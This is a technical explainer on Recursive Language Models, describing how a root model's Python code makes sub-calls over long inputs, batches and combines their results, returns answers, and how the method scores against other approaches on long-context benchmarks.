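Zhang and colleagues tested how much the examples in the system prompt affect the way GPT-5 divides up a task. They ran it as an RLM on OOLONG with different sets of worked examples and classified its first attempt to break down the task in each run. The examples improved both that first attempt and the final score. Even unrelated examples helped, probably because they show how to loop over pieces, send them to a model and store the replies.

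GPT-5 often recovered from a poor first split, but the first attempt still mattered for the final result. A bad split rarely makes the code fail. If GPT-5 tries to classify the questions by keyword, the code runs and produces a believable count, which later turns may use. Starting again also takes turns and money. The researchers controlled only the examples, so the experiment is better evidence about the examples than about the first split. Easier tasks may have led to both a good first split and a correct answer.

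Training may reduce the need for such guidance. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab added long planning instructions to their newer prompt because their models were unfamiliar with RLMs. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on short tasks with and without these instructions, and performance changed in roughly the same way during training on most tasks. The exception was MRCR, the test of finding one request among many similar ones, where the model trained without the instructions learned a method that was limited by its context window.

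### Syntax errors

The model also has to write its plan as valid Python. Python checks the syntax of a block of code before running it, so one missing bracket stops the whole block from running. At recursion depth one, Zhang and colleagues found at least one syntax error in a significantly larger share of Qwen3-Coder's runs than of GPT-5's, even among runs that ended with the correct answer.

At depth one, a syntax error is usually a minor problem because the root model receives the error message and can correct the code on its next turn, though this takes some extra time and tokens. Qwen3-Coder tends to write several code blocks in one turn, while GPT-5 more often gets the output of one block before writing the next. If an early block fails, later ones may depend on variables that it never created. At greater depths, the RLMs that the root model calls can make the same mistakes and return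 failed results to it. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason Qwen3-Coder did worse on average with deeper recursion.

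## How the model calls other models on fragments

Python can find and cut text, but it can't judge whether a question is about a place. For such judgements, the root model's code makes a sub-call:

```python
article = context[6]
winner = llm_query("Who won the beauty pageant in this article? "
                   "Reply with the name only.\n\n" + article)
```

`llm_query` takes a prompt string and returns the reply as a string, which Python stores in `winner`. The root model waits while the call runs, and it reads the reply only if its code prints it. According to the RLM README, if the session runs on a separate cloud machine, the function passes its request back to the main program, which makes the call.

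### What a sub-call receives

The called model receives only that string. It has no access to the user's question, the root model's history or the session's variables unless the code copies them into the prompt. In the beauty pageant run, GPT-5's last sub-call contained only one line of earlier findings and an instruction to leave out any middle names. That was enough for the task, but the called model could not have noticed from that line alone if the article had been the wrong one.

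The root model has to write prompts that make sense on their own. A model that doesn't know the date of the merger can't answer "Which of these payments came after the merger?" In their experiment on long reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues warned the root model that the sub-model "never sees the global problem". They told it to copy each sub-problem word for word and insert any earlier results that the sub-problem depended on.

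A short prompt contains little irrelevant text, which limits context rot. But separate calls can apply different standards. One call might label the question about the letters D.C. as an abbreviation, while another labels a similar question as a place. Defining the categories in the prompt makes this less likely. In the OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder's code put a one-line definition of each of the six categories into every prompt.

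### Calling another RLM

At a recursion depth of two or more, the session has a second function for pieces that are too long or complicated for one call:

```python
part = "\n".join(context[500:1000])
themes = rlm_query(part, "Which themes recur in these documents?")
```

`rlm_query` starts a complete RLM with its own Python session, in which `context` holds the text of `part`. The parent's code waits until the new RLM finishes, then stores its answer in `themes`. In the system prompt for deeper recursion, Zhang and colleagues recommend `llm_query` for summarising a chunk, extracting facts from it or answering a question about it. They reserve `rlm_query`, which is slower and more expensive, for sub-tasks that need to be split further or analysed in several steps.

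At the depth limit, `rlm_query` falls back to `llm_query`, which stops the chain of calls and lets the same code run at every level. However, `llm_query` calls a plain model, which, unlike an RLM, has to fit the text into its context window. Five hundred BrowseComp-Plus documents of average length contain about 16.5 million characters, 33 times the capacity that the system prompt gives for one sub-call. Code that passes them all to `rlm_query` in one call could work at one level and fail at the next.

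Each extra level can also multiply the number of calls. If the root model's code starts 80 RLMs and each makes 80 plain calls, the total is 80 + 6,400 = 6,480. *fast rlm*, an independent implementation, lets users set hard limits on the depth, the number of calls and the money spent. Readers of the paper may misunderstand its function names, because its `llm_query` starts a child agent that can write code and start children of its own. Zhang and colleagues' software uses `rlm_query` for this.

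### A cheaper model for the sub-calls

The root model and the sub-model can be different. Zhang and colleagues paired GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini to balance capability against the cost of the sub-calls.

This division of labor suits a task like labelling questions. The root model must work out an unfamiliar format, plan the work and write correct code, but it reads little text. The sub-calls do most of the reading, and each judgement is fairly easy. At $0.25 per million input tokens, GPT-5-mini can read an OOLONG file of 131,000 tokens for about 3 cents. When Zhang and colleagues gave such files directly to GPT-5, a run cost 14 cents on average, including the output.

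The cheaper model may make mistakes that the stronger one does not detect. If GPT-5-mini mislabels a question, the wrong label goes into a list with thousands of others, and GPT-5 may print only the totals. GPT-5 can have its code print a few questions beside their labels and check them, which takes little compute but catches only frequent errors.

A score for "RLM with GPT-5" measures GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together, and part of the cost saving over plain GPT-5 comes from GPT-5-mini's lower price.

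### From one line of code to thousands of calls

With a loop, one statement can label every question in a list:

```python
labels = [llm_query("Which of the six categories fits this "
                    "question? " + q) for q in questions]
```

The root model writes a few dozen tokens whether `questions` has ten entries or ten thousand. With 3,182 entries, the statement makes 3,182 calls, each with its own copy of the instructions. Batching puts several questions into each prompt:

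```python
def label_batch(batch):
    reply = llm_query("Label each question with one of the six "
                      "categories, one label per line.\n"
                      + "\n".join(batch))
    return reply.strip().split("\n")
```

The savings are easy to estimate. Suppose the instructions take 100 tokens and each entry takes 25, which is about right for the roughly 97 characters per line in the OOLONG-Pairs file. The input for 3,182 questions would then be:

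| Questions per call | Calls | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,182 | 398,000 |
| 5 | 637 | 143,000 |
| 30 | 107 | 90,000 |
| 100 | 32 | 83,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 80,000 |

Most of the token saving comes from the first few dozen questions per call. Going from 30 to 2,000 questions per call saves only another 10,000 tokens, although making fewer calls also reduces waiting when they run one after another.

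Large batches bring back the problem that sub-calls were supposed to avoid, because the model has to label as many as 2,000 questions in one prompt without losing track. If it skips the fifth question, `label_batch` returns one label too few, and every later label is matched to the wrong question. This hardly affects a count of questions about places, but it would ruin a list of which user asked what. The code can compare the number of labels with the number of questions and repeat the call if they differ. Qwen3-Coder's code for OOLONG-Pairs instead had the model return the user's number beside each label, so a skipped question did not shift the others.

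### A run with 3,182 questions

Qwen3-Coder's run on OOLONG query 212, in which the main loop covered only part of the file, also shows how the number of calls can become excessive. The task was to decide whether questions about descriptions and abstract concepts were more common than, less common than or as common as questions with numeric answers. The run cost $0.38.

After looking at the format, Qwen3-Coder defined a function that made a separate sub-call for each question, which would have meant 3,182 calls for the whole file. Zhang and colleagues present the run as an example of this habit. But before its longest printed loop, the model also wrote a function that handled questions in batches. The loop used batches of 30 and fell back on the single-question function when a batch caused an error.

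The first line of the loop limits how much of the file it covers:

```python
for i in range(0, min(1000, len(all_questions)), batch_size):
```

With a batch size of 30, `i` takes the values 0, 30, 60 and so on up to 990, which makes 34 batches. The last batch runs past the thousandth question, so the loop labels 1,020 questions, or 32% of the file. The comment "let's do 1000 questions" in the code shows that this limit was planned, despite the instruction not to estimate.

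The record of that turn lists 382 sub-calls and four code executions, including this loop. The loop took 112 seconds. If it had made all 382 calls one after another, each would have taken 0.3 seconds, which is implausibly fast. Thirty-four calls would have taken 3.3 seconds each, which fits the OOLONG-Pairs run, where eight batches of 100 took about 76 seconds. Most of the 382 calls therefore probably came from other code. Those other calls did not add to the loop's totals, because the loop set its counters to zero before starting.

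The final answer, that descriptions were less common, was correct, but a sample of this size could easily have given a wrong one. Suppose each of the two categories made up about a sixth of the file, the questions were in random order and every label was right. If one category led by 50 questions in the full file, a sample of 1,020 would fail to show that lead about 15% of the time. A sample also can't establish that the two categories are equally common, which was one of the three permitted answers.

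Zhang and colleagues conclude that far fewer sub-calls would probably have been enough. That is true of the method, since 107 batches of 30 questions would have covered them all. The run made too many calls, and its last count still left out two thirds of the data.

### The warning about batching

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 makes around ten sub-calls on a simple task of this kind, while Qwen3-Coder makes hundreds or thousands. With ten calls, each would cover about 318 questions. Qwen3-Coder's successful OOLONG runs averaged about 500 sub-calls. More calls may have helped it, because smaller batches are easier to label, but the average doesn't show that. The questions it got right may also have differed from those it got wrong. The small Qwen3-8B tended to make more sub-calls in failed runs.

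GPT-5 made few sub-calls on OOLONG, but on BrowseComp-Plus it made far more than the other models. Its use of sub-calls therefore depends on the task.

Zhang and colleagues added a warning for Qwen3-Coder that `llm_query` "incurs high runtime costs". They told the model to put as much into each call as reasonably possible, aiming for about 200,000 characters. But in their example, they recommended splitting 1,000 lines of information into chunks of five, which takes 200 calls instead of 1,000. Five OOLONG lines have about 500 characters, 1/400 of the target. A model that followed the target would label the file for query 212 in two calls, while one that copied the example would make 637.

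Query 212 suggests that the warning only partly worked. Zhang and colleagues kept each model's prompt fixed across their experiments, so Qwen3-Coder probably had the warning when it wrote a function that made one call per question. They gave Qwen3-8B, which has a much smaller context window, a more consistent example of 50 to 100 lines per call. The released software also has batched versions of both functions, but these take a list of prompts and make a separate call for each, and can run the calls in parallel.

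### The objection that these are only sub-agents

Many coding agents can already hand a job to a sub-agent, which is another model with its own context window. A main agent might have a sub-agent read a long file and report one fact, which keeps the file out of the main agent's context. In January 2026, when the RLM paper was posted to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader asked whether it was "just subagents" and called it a neat idea but not a new one.

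Another reader quoted a reply from the original blog post, in which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using several model calls in one system is not new. They argue that earlier agents divide up the task, while an RLM divides up the context and lets the model choose how. This distinction is weak because, as a third reader objected, people already use sub-agents to keep long material out of the main context, and the agent can decide how to divide the work as it goes.

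The paper's objection to Algorithm 2 is a stronger reply. A typical agent has to write out every request itself, while an RLM's code makes the requests. The code can also repeat only the calls that failed and pass the results to further calls, without the root model generating any more text. According to slides on RLMs on a Stanford University site, dated May 2026, most agent systems keep sub-agents outside the Python session, as a separate tool.

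The slides also summarise a theoretical result about models that issue each call themselves, with no context longer than *S* tokens. If calls can go only one level deep, such a system can handle only tasks that take up to about *S*² steps, roughly because the main context has room for at most *S* calls and each call can take at most *S* steps. The practical limit is lower, because a request and its reply take more than one token. At 100 tokens for each pair, GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens has room for 2,720 calls, too few to label the questions in query 212 one at a time. A loop has no such limit, because its calls take up no space in the root model's context unless the code prints the replies.

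The advantage mostly disappears for smaller jobs. If the questions are in a file that sub-agents can open, the main agent can ask one to label lines 1 to 30, another to label lines 31 to 60, and so on. At 100 tokens each, 107 such requests take about 10,700 tokens. The labels would take up more space if the sub-agents returned them directly, though they could write them to files. The agent would still have to issue all 107 requests, which a loop does more reliably if its author sets the right limit.

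A coding agent could also do what an RLM does by writing a script that calls a model through its provider's programming interface. The two differ in how the system is set up, and users can add the RLM setup to an existing agent.

The main experiments used a recursion depth of one. GPT-5's code called GPT-5-mini, which could not make further calls. Since no model called itself, it is fair to question whether this setup was recursive.

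### Earlier recursive systems

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several earlier systems let a model decide when to start further model calls, including THREAD and ReDel, both from 2024, and DisCIPL, from 2025. They argue that these systems divide tasks recursively but can't handle an input longer than the underlying model's context window. This argument is separate from the one about loops.

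The closest forerunner is the LLM-REPL, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models*, built for tasks such as online shopping. The model writes code in a Python session, and the code can start child sessions, each with a model writing its own code. To start one, the model simply calls a function that doesn't exist. Suppose it writes this:

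```python
for i in range(5):
    matching.extend(filter_page(description))
    act("click [Next >]")
```

If nobody has defined `filter_page`, Python raises an error. The program catches the error, has the model write a description of the missing task, and opens a child session to carry it out. The child can start its own children in the same way, for example to list the products on a page and to check each one. The child shares no variables with its parent. It calls `get_args()` to collect what the parent passed and `answer()` to return a result. The parent's loop then continues.

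The LLM-REPL therefore had recursion, Python sessions and model calls inside loops more than a year before the RLM paper. Its children also keep their history between calls, whereas each of an RLM's plain `llm_query` calls starts without the history of the others. When the code calls `filter_page` again, the child continues from its work on the first page, which helps it treat the second page the same way.

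Liu and colleagues also compared the LLM-REPL with THREAD, which could save variables and run single lines of Python but had no loops. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the LLM-REPL succeeded 97.0% of the time and THREAD 95.5%. The gap was much larger on real shopping sites, where a task might be to check every printer in the search results and add the suitable ones to the cart. There the LLM-REPL reached 39.6% of an expert's score and THREAD scored zero. Liu and colleagues had to modify THREAD to run it with GPT-4o-mini, which may have lowered its scores. Still, the results fit the argument for having code make the calls, since loops should help most with repetitive work.

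Without child sessions, the number of successes on 25 tasks from WebShop, a simulated store, fell from 13 to 6 with GPT-3.5 and from 11 to 5 with GPT-4o-mini. The samples are small, but the drop was similar for both models.

The main novelty of RLMs is keeping the entire input outside the model's context. The LLM-REPL did this only partly. Its `get_obs()` function returned the current web page as a string, so code could search a long page without the model retyping it, but the system also printed each page into the sessions that the model read. The real shopping pages had at most about 20,000 tokens, and the largest inputs in the RLM paper are 550 times as long.

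RLMs also need less preparation for each new task. Liu and colleagues gave their models worked demonstrations by an expert, including the code for the child sessions. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 13 of the 25 shopping tasks with all the demonstrations, but on only 7 when they removed the one for an important child session. Zhang and colleagues used one general prompt per model for all their benchmarks, with no solved examples from those benchmarks. Much of this difference is probably because GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder are far better programmers than GPT-3.5.

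## How partial results are combined into an answer

When the sub-calls finish, the Python session may hold thousands of short replies, which the root model must combine into one answer. It can write code that counts or matches the replies, or send them all to one more model call. It can also work through the document in order and have each call update a running note. Zhang and colleagues' main system prompt includes worked examples of the combining call and the running note but not of code that tallies labels, so Qwen3-Coder wrote its tallying code without an example from the prompt.

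### Counting and matching in code

Code works well when the replies have a fixed form, such as a label or a number. Suppose `labels` is a list that pairs each user's number with the category of one question:

```python
from collections import Counter, defaultdict
counts = Counter(label for user, label in labels)
by_user = defaultdict(set)
for user, label in labels:
    by_user[user].add(label)
```

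`counts` holds the total for each category, and `by_user` holds the set of categories each user asked about. Code can also combine these labels with facts it reads directly from the text. One OOLONG-Pairs query asks for pairs of users who have each asked about a person or a place, and whose questions about people were all asked after 6 January 2023. Only a model can judge which questions are about people, but Python can compare the dates because every line contains one.

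The arithmetic is reliable. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, built its own version of the RLM and described its tests in *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*. One part of OOLONG supplies the label for every entry, so the model only has to combine them. On these tasks, GPT-5-mini made no sub-calls, used regular expressions and scored perfectly at every input length. On the same kind of data without labels, it did worse as an RLM than it did without the RLM setup. The errors in a tally therefore come mostly from the labels or from how the code reads them.

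Code that reads the sub-calls' replies can miscount them without raising an error. In the OOLONG run on query 212, Qwen3-Coder's code searched each reply for the full phrase "description and abstract concept", so a reply of just "description" would have added to neither total. A failed call can also go unnoticed. DSPy's batched sub-call function returns a string beginning with `[ERROR]` in place of a failed reply, so that one failure doesn't stop the whole batch. A loop that counts replies containing "location" would treat that string as a question about something else. As a simple safeguard, the code can add up all the categories, compare the sum with the number of questions, and print any reply that matched nothing.

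These checks don't find wrong labels, and a total can be correct despite many of them. If a file has 500 questions about places, and the sub-calls miss 25 of them but wrongly include 25 others, the count is still 500, but a list made from the same labels would have 50 mistakes.

### A further model call

Free text is harder for code to combine. In the run on the 900,000-token code repository (query 44 of a benchmark called CodeQA), each of the four statements was a paragraph that made several claims. One of them, for example, covered both a tool for captioning images and training on several graphics cards. Once the sub-calls had collected clues from the parts of the repository, GPT-5 gave all the clues to a separate sub-call, which chose the answer. In simplified form:

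```python
clues = [llm_query("What here supports or contradicts these "
                   "statements?\n" + statements + "\n" + part)
         for part in parts]
choice = llm_query("Use these clues to choose the one correct "
                   "statement.\n" + statements + "\n"
                   + "\n".join(clues))
```

Reading the whole repository once with GPT-5-mini costs about $0.225, so the run's total cost of $0.27 is consistent with one nearly complete reading and a small amount of other work.

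The combining model can weigh clues that use different words for the same thing, which a tally can't. But it reads only the clues, not the repository, so it can't recover a fact that an earlier call left out. Facts that matter only in combination are especially easy to lose. If one part of the repository defines a setting for several graphics cards and another part ignores it, the sub-call that reads the first part may report that the feature exists, while the sub-call that reads the second may report nothing.

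Duplicates are another problem. One example in Zhang and colleagues' prompt divides a collection of documents into ten groups and asks how many jobs a certain man had. If the sub-call for one group returns "2" and the sub-call for another returns "3", the true total for those groups could be anything from three to five, because the same job may appear in both. If the sub-calls name the jobs, the combining call can remove the duplicates. The prompt also tells each sub-call to answer only if it is confident. This reduces guessing, but a sub-call that finds only part of the evidence may not report it.

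When a model combines the replies from the sub-calls, they must all fit in its context window. At 100 tokens each, 3,182 replies total about 318,000 tokens, which is more than GPT-5 accepts as input. The code can instead have the model combine them in groups and then combine the results, much as Jeff Wu and colleagues summarised whole books in 2021, though each extra level may lose some information.

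Asking every sub-call for an exact quotation and a document number makes some of these errors detectable. The test `quote in context[i]` can then catch an invented quotation without another model call, although a model can still misread a real one.

### A running note

In both of these methods the sub-calls work independently. A running note makes each call depend on the one before:

```python
note = "Nothing yet."
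for section in context:
    note = llm_query("Question: " + question
                     + "\nNotes so far: " + note
                     + "\nUpdate the notes from this section:\n"
                     + section)
```

This suits text in which the order matters. The book example in the prompt is the question of whether Gryffindor won the House Cup in the first Harry Potter novel because it was in the lead. Gryffindor is last until the headmaster awards extra points at the end, so a call that reads the final chapter needs the earlier standings.

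The example code in the prompt would not accumulate notes across sections. It reads from a variable that doesn't exist, but correcting the name would leave a more serious mistake. For every section except the last, the sub-call receives the section and the question but no earlier notes, and its reply overwrites the previous one. The last call would therefore have notes only from the second-to-last section. A capable model may well infer what the example is meant to do and write a correct version, but a model that copies it closely would lose the notes from almost all the earlier sections.

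A working note has the same weakness as compaction, because each update can drop a detail that matters later. The earliest facts are most at risk because they go through the most updates. If each update keeps a given fact with 99% probability, the fact has only a 45% chance of surviving 80 updates (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). A mistake can also persist, since later calls treat the note as established. The calls can't run in parallel, so processing 80 sections means waiting for 80 calls in turn. However, the original text is still in `context`, so if the code saves each version of the note in a list, the root model can find where a fact disappeared and read that section again.

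### FINAL and FINAL_VAR

A run ends when the root model marks something as its answer. The prompt gives it two ways to do this, both to be written in its reply, outside the code. `FINAL(Maria Dalmacio)` returns the text between the parentheses, and `FINAL_VAR(pairs_text)` returns the contents of the variable `pairs_text`.

`FINAL` brings back the length limit of Algorithm 2, because the model has to write the answer itself. This doesn't matter for short answers, such as a name or a count. To return a long list, the model would also have to print it in pieces, because the program truncates printed output, and then copy out each piece. With `FINAL_VAR`, the model writes only a few tokens, however long the variable is.

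How long an answer can be depends on whether code supplies the value, and the tag's name does not reliably indicate this. Hugging Face's *REPL Environment for OpenEnv* makes `FINAL` a Python function, so `print(FINAL(count))` returns the contents of `count`, and the answer can be as long as that variable. An early page of RLM's own documentation, *REPL Environments*, also lists `FINAL_VAR` as a function for use inside code, although the paper's prompt forbids using it there. RLM's example is `FINAL_VAR(summary)`, while Hugging Face puts the variable's name in quotation marks. In ordinary Python, the first form passes the variable's contents and the second passes only its name, so a model that mixes them up may get an error or the wrong text unless the program accepts both.

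Models sometimes get the tags wrong. If a model writes `FINAL(final_result)` as plain text, the answer returned is the variable name "final_result" instead of the data it holds. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of mistake often enough in Qwen3-Coder's runs that they corrected it before using the runs as training data. They also saw models submit a plan as the final answer. They added minor safeguards, but expect the problem to go away only when developers train models to work as RLMs.

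Prime Intellect dropped the tags. Its version starts each run with a dictionary:

```python
answer = {"content": "", "ready": False}
```

The run ends only when the model sets `answer["ready"]` to `True`, so a plan in its ordinary text can't end the run by accident. Every answer comes from a variable, and the model can revise a draft over several turns by writing to `answer["content"]` repeatedly. To test this, the company had models copy awkward text, about 500 characters by default. The text was in the model's own context, not in a Python variable, so the model couldn't copy it with a line of code. But it could write a first attempt, print it and fix the errors with string replacement. GPT-5-mini copied more accurately as an RLM than by itself, especially on JSON data. The company's own model, INTELLECT-3, copied less accurately as an RLM unless the prompt explained this procedure. With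 only 50 examples of each type of text, the smaller differences may be noise.

In DSPy, the model ends a run by calling `SUBMIT` in its code. The module checks that each part of the answer is present and has the right type, and returns any error to the model so it can try again. This check rejects a sentence where the program needs a number, but it can't detect a wrong number. If the model uses up its turns without submitting, a separate step reads the history and writes the answer directly. That step can recover a short answer that the code has already printed. A long list is harder to recover because the step has to write it out from whatever fragments appear in the history.

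### A list of 8,515 pairs

In a run on Query 3 of OOLONG-Pairs, the model built an answer in code but then failed to return it. The task was to list every pair of users who had each asked at least one question about a description or abstract concept, or about an abbreviation. Zhang and colleagues ask for the pairs themselves because a count would be too easy. If *n* users qualify, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the code could calculate the count without listing any.

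Qwen3-Coder did all the necessary work in its first turn. After labelling the 787 questions in batches, it grouped the labels by user and found 131 users who qualified. Two nested loops then built the pairs:

```python
users = sorted(target_users)
pairs = []
for i in range(len(users)):
    for j in range(i + 1, len(users)):
        pairs.append((users[i], users[j]))
```

The first user pairs with the other 130, the second with the remaining 129, and so on, which makes

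131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs.

Starting the inner loop at `i + 1` prevents repeated pairs, and sorting puts the lower number first in each pair, as the question required. The pairing took 0.002 seconds.

At about 15 characters a pair, the list has 128,000 characters, or roughly 32,000 tokens. Some models could write that much in one reply, but slowly and with many chances for error. A model with room for 128,000 output tokens could list the pairs for only about 260 users. In another published run, the code built 10,731 pairs, which is the number of pairs among 147 users. It printed the first five and returned the whole list with `FINAL_VAR`.

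On query 3, the code had stored the formatted list in a variable called `final_result` and printed its first 50 lines. Qwen3-Coder tried to return its answer with `FINAL_VAR`, but the run continued. Zhang and colleagues think the likely causes were a prompt they had not tuned for this model and the model's lack of training as an RLM. Qwen3-Coder spent the next three turns checking the pairs, printing the first and last of them and computing statistics. Then it started again with new sub-calls, and repeated the whole process five times. When the program finally prompted it for an answer, it wrote out a new one, which was wrong, instead of returning the list stored in the variable.

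The run cost $1.12. If every pass cost about the same, stopping after the first would have cost around 20 cents. The outcome doesn't show whether the stored list was correct, since that depends on the labels. The model's checks don't show it either, because they tested only the loops, which worked. The model discarded the results of its earlier labelling passes. It would have had a better check if it had kept them and looked at the questions whose labels differed between passes.

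### Why missing a few users loses many pairs

Lists of pairs are much less forgiving than counts. Suppose *n* users really qualify and the labels identify *k* of them. The code then finds *k*(*k* − 1)/2 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 correct pairs. If *p* = *k*/*n* is the share of users found, the share of pairs found is

*p* × (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) ≈ *p*².

If all 131 users in query 3 were correct and there were no others, a run with weaker labels would do as follows:

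| Users found | Share of users | Pairs found | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | 95% | 7,626 | 90% |
| 118 | 90% | 6,903 | 81% |
| 105 | 80% | 5,460 | 64% |
| 66 | 50% | 2,145 | 25% |

It makes no difference which users are missing. Including wrong users does similar damage by adding wrong pairs. Adding 13 wrong users to the 131 right ones gives 144 users and 10,296 pairs, of which 17% are wrong. Both kinds of error lower the benchmark's F1 score. GPT-5 scored 58.0 as an RLM at depth one, which could result from finding about 76% of the right users if about 24% of the users found were wrong.

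The effect of one wrong label depends on the wording of the query. If the condition is "at least one", a user who asked two qualifying questions drops out only if the sub-calls mislabel both. Half of the 20 queries pair two different groups of users, and most of these include an "exactly one" or "exactly two" condition for one of the groups, so one question wrongly labeled as qualifying can disqualify a user who belongs in the list. In queries that pair two groups, the share of pairs found is the product of the shares of users found in each group, so finding 90% of one group and 80% of the other gives 72% of the pairs.

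### Linked sub-problems

In the tasks so far, the sub-calls could all run before the code combined anything. In LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long reasoning problems by Sumeet Ramesh Motwani and colleagues, the answer to one sub-problem is needed to solve the next, so the RLM has to combine results as it goes. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, the best model in the benchmark's own paper, alone and as an RLM with a recursion depth of one, each with and without written hints on how to break the problems down.

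The hints give the RLM a complete procedure. The root model first asks a sub-call to copy out every sub-problem and list which others it depends on, without solving anything. It stores the answers to solved sub-problems in a dictionary called `answers`. In each round, the code picks the sub-problems whose dependencies are all in the dictionary, inserts those earlier answers into the new prompts, and sends the prompts together. If two sub-problems depend on each other, the model tries a value for one, works out the rest, and checks whether the result is consistent. At the end, the code assembles the final answer from the dictionary.

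Storing answers this way prevents recall errors, but wrong answers still carry over into later steps. If each of 20 linked answers is right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. The hints therefore instruct the model to verify each answer before using it, either by checking that it is plausible or by making a second sub-call with different wording and accepting the answer only if the two agree. Two calls to the same model may still make the same mistake. The sample code in the hints, however, puts each reply straight into `answers` without verifying it, so a model that ran the code unchanged would use unverified results in later rounds.

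The percentages of problems solved were:

| Setup | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM's overall gain came mainly from logic and chess, with a smaller gain in chemistry. It scored below the plain model in mathematics (5.6 versus 26.0) and computer science (11.0 versus 40.4). With hints, it scored above the plain model in both. The hints include a warning that merely thinking harder in the Python session scores about 0%. They also require the root model to send all reasoning to sub-calls, without doing any mathematics itself or writing code that solves a sub-problem.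 This suggests that the root model had been doing too much of the work itself.

Hints alone were not enough. A similar set, without the details about sub-calls, lowered the plain model's score from 38.7 to 28.6. Zhang and colleagues explain that the plain model became confused on the more program-like tasks, where it had nothing like a Python session to keep the sub-problems separate. But human guidance also contributed a good deal to the 65.6, because the root model had detailed instructions fitted to this kind of problem. In the main experiments, it decided for itself how to divide each task.

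Mathematics is the exception to the pattern. The plain model with hints solved 37.0% of those problems, more than the RLM did with or without hints. Prime Intellect also found that GPT-5-mini did worse on mathematics as an RLM, although it could run Python with the same libraries in both setups. Encouraging it to use sub-calls lowered its score, and even then it made few of them. Prime Intellect's problems were competition-style questions with no chain of linked answers, so difficulty passing results from one step to the next can't be the whole explanation.

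## How the method scores against the alternatives

Zhang and colleagues compared RLMs with other methods on four tests with long inputs. They used a fifth, S-NIAH, to see how accuracy changes as the input grows.

| Test | Tasks | Tokens per input | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 50 | 8,192 to 1,048,576 | One phrase or number |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 150 | 6 to 11 million | A few documents out of 1,000 |
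| CodeQA | 50 | 23,000 to 4.2 million | A few files in a code repository |
| OOLONG | 50 | 131,000 | Nearly every entry |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 20 | 32,000 | Nearly every pair of entries |

### What the tests measure

S-NIAH comes from RULER, an older benchmark. Leading models could already solve RULER's needle tasks at a million tokens, so an RLM has little room to improve on their scores. S-NIAH is mainly useful as an easy case to compare with OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs.

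The full BrowseComp-Plus benchmark has 830 questions about a shared collection that Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab estimate at roughly 456 million tokens. For the RLM paper, Zhang and colleagues drew 150 questions at random and supplied 1,000 documents with each, or about 2% of the collection. Every set included the documents needed to answer the question, so a model never had to conclude that the answer was missing. The researchers picked the rest at random, without making sure to include the collection's "hard negatives", which are documents that look relevant but don't give the answer. Most of the 1,000 documents were therefore probably unrelated to the question, which makes a keyword search like the one for "dinengdeng" easier than it would be in a thousand reports from a single company.

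OOLONG gives partial credit for numbers. If the right answer is *y* and the model answers *ŷ*, the score is

0.75^|*y* − *ŷ*|.

If the right count is 500, an answer of 499 scores 0.75, 496 scores 0.32, and 490 scores 0.06, although it is only 2% off. Answers that are not counts are marked right or wrong. A method that labels a sample of the entries can therefore do well on questions about which category is more common and score almost nothing on exact counts.

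CodeQA is the code repository section of the LongBench-v2 benchmark. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), which tests a variant of the RLM on the same data, reports that CodeQA has 50 tasks. Each task has four answer options, so random guessing would score 25%.

The RLM has its largest lead over other agents on OOLONG-Pairs, which is also the test with the fewest tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote its 20 queries themselves.

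Small differences in score may be due to chance because the tests have so few tasks. On a test of 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, and a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The margin is about 4.5 points for a score near 91% on the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

### The October 2025 results

The first published scores were more dramatic than the later ones. In their October 2025 post, Zhang and Khattab reported that an RLM using the cheaper GPT-5-mini gave more than twice as many correct answers as GPT-5 alone on OOLONG inputs of about 132,000 tokens. An RLM using GPT-5 correctly answered all 20 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions they tried when given 1,000 documents.

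Both results shrank in the full paper. On OOLONG, the RLM's lead over GPT-5 fell to about 27%, even though GPT-5 now served as the root model. On BrowseComp-Plus, the score fell from 100% on 20 questions to 91.3% on 150. The BrowseComp-Plus drop is not surprising, since a method that is right 91% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting 20 questions in a row right. The OOLONG drop is harder to explain by chance alone, so the earlier doubling is a poor guide to what users should expect.

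### Scores with GPT-5

The May 2026 version of the paper has the fullest comparison. The scores below are percentages, except those for OOLONG-Pairs, which are F1 scores on the same 0-to-100 scale.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with BM25 search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
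| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, document in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | about 52 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.1), document in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| RLM, depth one | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

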